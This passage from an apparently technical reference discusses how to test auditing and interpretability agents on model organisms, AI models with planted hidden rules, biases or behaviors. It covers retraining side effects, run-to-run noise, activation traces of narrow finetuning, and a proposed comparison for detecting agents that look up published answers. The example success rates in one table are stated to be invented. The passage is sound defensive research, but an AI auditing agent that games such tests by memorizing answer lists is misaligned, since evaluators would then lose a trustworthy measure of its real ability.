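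This is evidence that side effects can alter a tool's success even when the planted rule stays the same. Its practical importance for Pando is less clear, because Zhong and colleagues had found that the logit lens's output there depended very little on the rule. For RelP, the most useful internal tool in their tests, the four measures explained 14% of the variation, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the nine tools tested. The analysis also concerns only differences between pairs, so it doesn't show whether the retrained models were easier or harder on average.

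Another experiment suggests that testers can't correct for side effects with a single formula. Wang and colleagues planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and recommending low doses for Asian patients. An agent investigated 163 models that showed one of these biases often enough. It succeeded most often with the race bias and least often with the age bias.

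The relationship between side effects and difficulty depended on the bias. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40). The side effects may not have caused these differences, but the correlations suggest that a model closer to its base model isn't always easier or always harder to investigate.

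Makers who want to match two copies can at least adjust a model after training. Wang and colleagues do this by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the base model:

new parameters = (1 − *q*) × base parameters + *q* × trained parameters

At *q* = 1 the model keeps all its training, and at *q* = 0 it becomes the base model again. For one model with the age bias, lowering *q* to 0.8 barely changed the behavior rate, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved closer to the base model's. The behavior became too rare at *q* = 0.6 or below.

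### Variation between runs

Inconsistency in the investigator can also look like a difference between models. Wang and colleagues ran the same RelP investigator five times on each of two Pando models. It found the rule every time on the model with a rule of depth 1. On the model with a rule of depth 3, it proposed a different rule in almost every run and never found the true one. Its accuracy in those five runs was 76%, 87%, 47%, 57% and 77%.

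A tester who ran the investigator once on the published model and once on a retrained copy could have seen a fall from 87% to 47% even if the models did not differ. Wang and colleagues therefore ran every test five times, discarded the best and worst results, and averaged the other three. Even an ordinary average of five runs like these has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 10.

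### Readable traces of narrow training

Changing the planted behavior makes a memorized answer wrong, but the training may also reveal the new behavior. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a single narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text.

They ran 10,000 passages of general text through each organism and its original model, and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. They then decoded these averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts an activation into a word-repetition prompt and records which words the model produces. They also used the differences for steering. When they steered a model trained on false baking facts and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote something like a scientific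 recipe for a cake.

An agent with the activation differences investigated 33 organisms trained on subjects as varied as false facts, risky financial advice, a love of cats and a game with a secret word. When it could also send five prompts to the organism and the original model, it identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. With no prompts, it did so for 82%. The best agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, although it could send 50 prompts.

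Traces like these make lookup harder to detect, because lookup could add at most 9 points to a score of 91% earned without it, compared with 61 points to a score of 39%. A small drop in score on new behaviors is therefore weak evidence against lookup when an agent can read the traces.

Memorization could raise an agent's score more on details than on the broad subject. The agent with the activation differences gave a detailed and largely correct description for only 30% of the organisms, and the agent without them did so for 1%. An agent that had memorized the published descriptions could give all the details, but testers who score only the broad subject would miss this advantage.

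Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When all the training examples are about cakes, a model can predict them better by always giving text about cakes a higher probability. The researchers tested this by setting the organism's activations along the average difference to the original model's values. The organism then predicted its training documents less well, but its predictions of general text improved in two of three models.

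They found that mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, even with one unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject. With equal amounts, their agents generally no longer identified the subject. But some models also learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues kept expression rates similar and found no consistent benefit from mixing in equal amounts of unrelated data. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, the activation oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Part of the improvement in the first study may therefore have come from weaker behaviors, though the two studies also used different data and tools.

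Mixing in chat data can also leave its own trace. In all six comparisons by Wang and colleagues, it made the medical models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one dataset, the models used bulleted lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

### Changing the answer or keeping the difficulty

The changes least likely to alter a model organism's difficulty also leave the answer unchanged. If testers retrain the organism on reordered data, an agent that recites a published list of behaviors will do as well on the new model as on the old one. Reordering can expose only knowledge tied to a particular copy, such as what the agent read in an answer file that came with it. Training in a new behavior makes the old answer wrong, but it usually changes the difficulty too.

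The table lists what the makers of a testbed can vary.

| What changes | Does the answer change? | Evidence on difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the training data | No | Little effect, but tested only on cake models that were hard to interpret anyway |
| Wording of the training text | No | Not tested separately from other changes to the data |
| Trigger | In part | Not tested separately from the behavior |
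| Behavior | Yes | Large differences between AuditBench's behaviors |
| Process that generates the training data | No | Synthetic data made the submarine models generally harder for the logit lens and steering |
| Training objective | No | Large differences at similar expression rates, with no consistent ranking |
| Distillation from another organism | No | Accuracy of activation oracles was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for direct training |
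| Base model | No | The ranking of training methods sometimes changes |
| Rule of the same depth in Pando | Yes | Equal on average if the rules are random draws, but individual rules differ |

The last row comes closest to changing the answer while keeping the difficulty the same. If a program draws both the published and the new rules at random from all rules of depth 3, neither set should be harder on average. The training process can also stay the same, since only the rule changes.

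Rules of equal depth can differ in difficulty. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models, their standard settings reached the required accuracy on 7 of the 20 rules of depth 4, while the other 13 needed stronger training. Comparing one published rule with one new rule is therefore unreliable, but differences in difficulty tend to cancel out over many rules.

The same idea could work for behaviors that have no formula. The makers of a testbed could write many behaviors and choose at random which to publish. The behaviors would differ greatly in difficulty, but the published and unpublished sets would be equally hard on average.

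### A crossed comparison

This reference proposes a comparison that none of the studies above has carried out. Testers would use published and unpublished behaviors, each in both released and newly trained models, to estimate the effects of lookup and retraining separately.

The makers write a set of behaviors and choose half at random. They train a model on each behavior and release all the models, but publish the answers only for the chosen half. Later, they train a new model on each behavior, with the same method and similar expression rates, and keep these models private. An agent then investigates all four groups, which are the original and retrained models with and without published answers. The success rates in this example are invented.

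| Behaviors | Released models | Newly trained models | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Unpublished | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

The agent can't have looked up the unpublished behaviors, so the 5-point fall in the second row estimates how much harder the new models are. The fall in the first row is 10 points larger, and those extra 10 points measure what the agent gains from knowing which released model has which published behavior. This is the same subtraction as the one for unpublished word problems.

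On the new models, the agent's success rate is also 10 points higher for published behaviors than for unpublished ones. It can't have learned in advance which new model has which behavior, but it may have learned the published list and be choosing from it. The makers chose at random which behaviors to publish, so the published ones should be no easier on average. Testers can check this with an agent whose training ended before publication and which has no access to the web or the answer files. It should do about equally well on both sets.

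Other researchers may discover and publish the released models' unpublished behaviors. An existing testbed such as AuditBench has no models with unpublished behaviors, so its owners would have to add some. The comparison also can't show whether an agent relies on traces of narrow training, because these could help it in all four groups and would cancel out in the subtraction.

The comparison needs a large testbed. With 100 models in each group, one run per model and independent results, the 10-point estimate for knowledge of the released models would have a standard error of about 10 points. The estimate would need about 370 models per group to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Running the agent several times on each model reduces the noise from the agent but not the differences between behaviors. Because the comparison needs so many behaviors, the first trial would be easier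 with Pando than with AuditBench.
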